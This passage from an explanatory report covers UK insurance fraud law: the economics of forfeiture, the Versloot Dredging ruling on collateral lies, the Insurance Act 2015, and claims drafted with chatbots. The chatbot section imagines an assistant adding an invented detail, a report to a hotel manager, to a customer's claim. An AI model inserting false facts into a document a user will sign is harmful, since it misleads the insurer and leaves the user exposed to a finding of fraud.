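Forfeiture deters small additions to large genuine claims much better than it deters large additions to small ones. Adding £842, the gap in Miss A's case, to a payment of £8,003 loses money on average if the insurer catches more than about one attempt in ten. The driver in the earlier example, who was entitled to $500 for a dent and claimed $1,700 with an edited photo, would gain on average unless the insurer caught about seven in ten.

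The law treats a lie differently if it doesn't change what the insurer owes. In the UK Supreme Court's *Versloot Dredging BV v HDI Gerling Industrie Versicherung AG* (2016), water had flooded a ship's engine room and ruined the main engine. The owners claimed about €3.2 million. To strengthen the claim and speed up payment, they lied to the insurers' solicitors, saying the crew had reported hearing an alarm at noon but could not investigate because the ship was rolling. The policy covered the flood whether or not the alarm had sounded. Two lower courts let the insurers refuse payment, but the Supreme Court reversed them by four to one.

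The majority called such a lie collateral. It reasoned that the lie makes no financial difference to either side, because the insurer owed the money anyway, and that losing the entire claim would be disproportionate. Lord Mance dissented. He would have barred a claim if the lie had significantly improved its prospects when the customer told it, whatever the court discovered later.

| What the claimant did | Example | Result |
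|---|---|---|
| Invented the loss | Claimed for a camera that was never stolen | The insurer pays nothing |
| Exaggerated a real loss | Sent a £9,080 invoice for a £7,183 repair | The insurer pays nothing, not even the £7,183 |
| Lied about a real loss without changing the amount due | Forged a lost receipt for a stolen camera, at its true price | The insurer still owes the money |

The last row matters more now that anyone can forge a replacement for a lost receipt in a minute. Under Lord Mance's test, the camera's owner would probably get nothing. Under the majority's test, the owner keeps the claim but has to prove the loss some other way to an insurer that has just found a forgery, and few people would go to court over a £300 camera. The majority's premise that the insurer loses nothing is also weaker now, because the insurer has to spend money investigating each forged receipt, even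 when the camera was real.

Insurers may try to avoid this result through their policies. Miss A's policy counted submitting a document known to be "forged or false in any respect" as fraud, which would cover the replacement receipt. But the *Insurance Act 2015* cancels consumer terms that leave the customer worse off than its own rules on fraudulent claims. A customer with a real loss could argue that such a clause has no effect, though the Act is unclear on whether that argument would succeed.

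### Claims written by chatbots

In November 2026 the British trade press covered customers who use chatbots to write their claims. In *Axa’s Parr warns AI-assisted claims risk normalising fraud*, Hughes (2026) reported the concerns of Karl Parr, a claims director at Axa who wants opportunistic fraud to become socially unacceptable. A day later, in *How ChatGPT is turning honest claimants into insurance fraudsters*, Hughes (2026) put part of the responsibility on insurers and technology companies.

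A chatbot can turn an honest claim into a false one without the customer noticing. Suppose a traveller types that their phone fell into a hotel pool and asks for a persuasive claim. The draft might add that they reported the accident to the manager straight away, because claims often include this detail. If they didn't report it and sign the draft without reading it, they will submit a false statement.

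The explanatory notes cite *Derry v Peek* (1889) for the meaning of fraud. Under that case, a false statement is fraudulent if the person making it knows it is false, doesn't believe it or doesn't care whether it is true. A traveller who skimmed the draft and missed the sentence was careless, which isn't fraud. One who noticed the sentence and sent the draft anyway made a false statement knowingly, which meets the definition. Even then, the invented report to the manager would be a collateral lie unless the policy made such a report a condition of payment.

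Insurers seem to know that intent is hard to judge from a document. In Verisk's survey, 53% of claims professionals believed that at least half of policyholders who alter photos or documents don't realise it may count as fraud. If they are right, an insurer that treats every alteration as fraud will refuse many people who never meant to deceive. Miss H retyped her quotes by hand, but many people would now ask a chatbot to tidy them up.

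Chatbots also help people argue their claims. Barry (2026), in *How the rise in AI claimants could change PI*, writes that AI lets claimants make increasingly sophisticated pseudo-legal demands. Barry handles claims under professional indemnity insurance, which covers professionals such as accountants when clients seek compensation for bad work. Someone has to read and answer these demands, which raises the cost of handling even a small, honest claim. Customers may also rely too heavily on a chatbot's analysis. In *DRN-5723940*, an insurer had refused a driver's claim, and an investigator thought the driver's AI report was not reliable evidence.

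### Compared with a refused refund

An insurer knows its customer's name, address and car, and often the claims they made elsewhere, while a marketplace may know only a phone number. Disposable accounts, which make small refund fraud easy, are therefore harder to use against insurers, although the fraudsters who used a tradesman's van showed that a stolen identity can work instead.

Insurers can also impose heavier penalties. Aviva counted 37 years of prison and suspended sentences in 2025 for the most serious fraud against its brands, including one case of a deliberate crash with claims worth £470,000, according to eWeek's *UK Insurers Face AI-Doctored Claims*. An inflated claim for a suitcase is unlikely to lead to prison, but the insurer can cancel the policy and add the claimant to a shared register at very little cost. A driver with a fraud marker may then struggle to get motor cover,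 which the law requires, whereas a shopper banned from one shop can usually buy the same shirt from another.

The same power makes mistakes worse for honest people, so the law gives them more protection than shoppers usually have. An insurer has to pay what it owes within a reasonable time, and a customer can take a refusal to the ombudsman, but this protection depends on people using it. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses a £300 claim and, if the customer complains and wins, must pay £500 in compensation on top of the claim. Refusing still saves the insurer money unless more than three in eight of the customers it wrongly refuses complain and win, and many may well decide that a £300 suitcase isn't worth months of letters.
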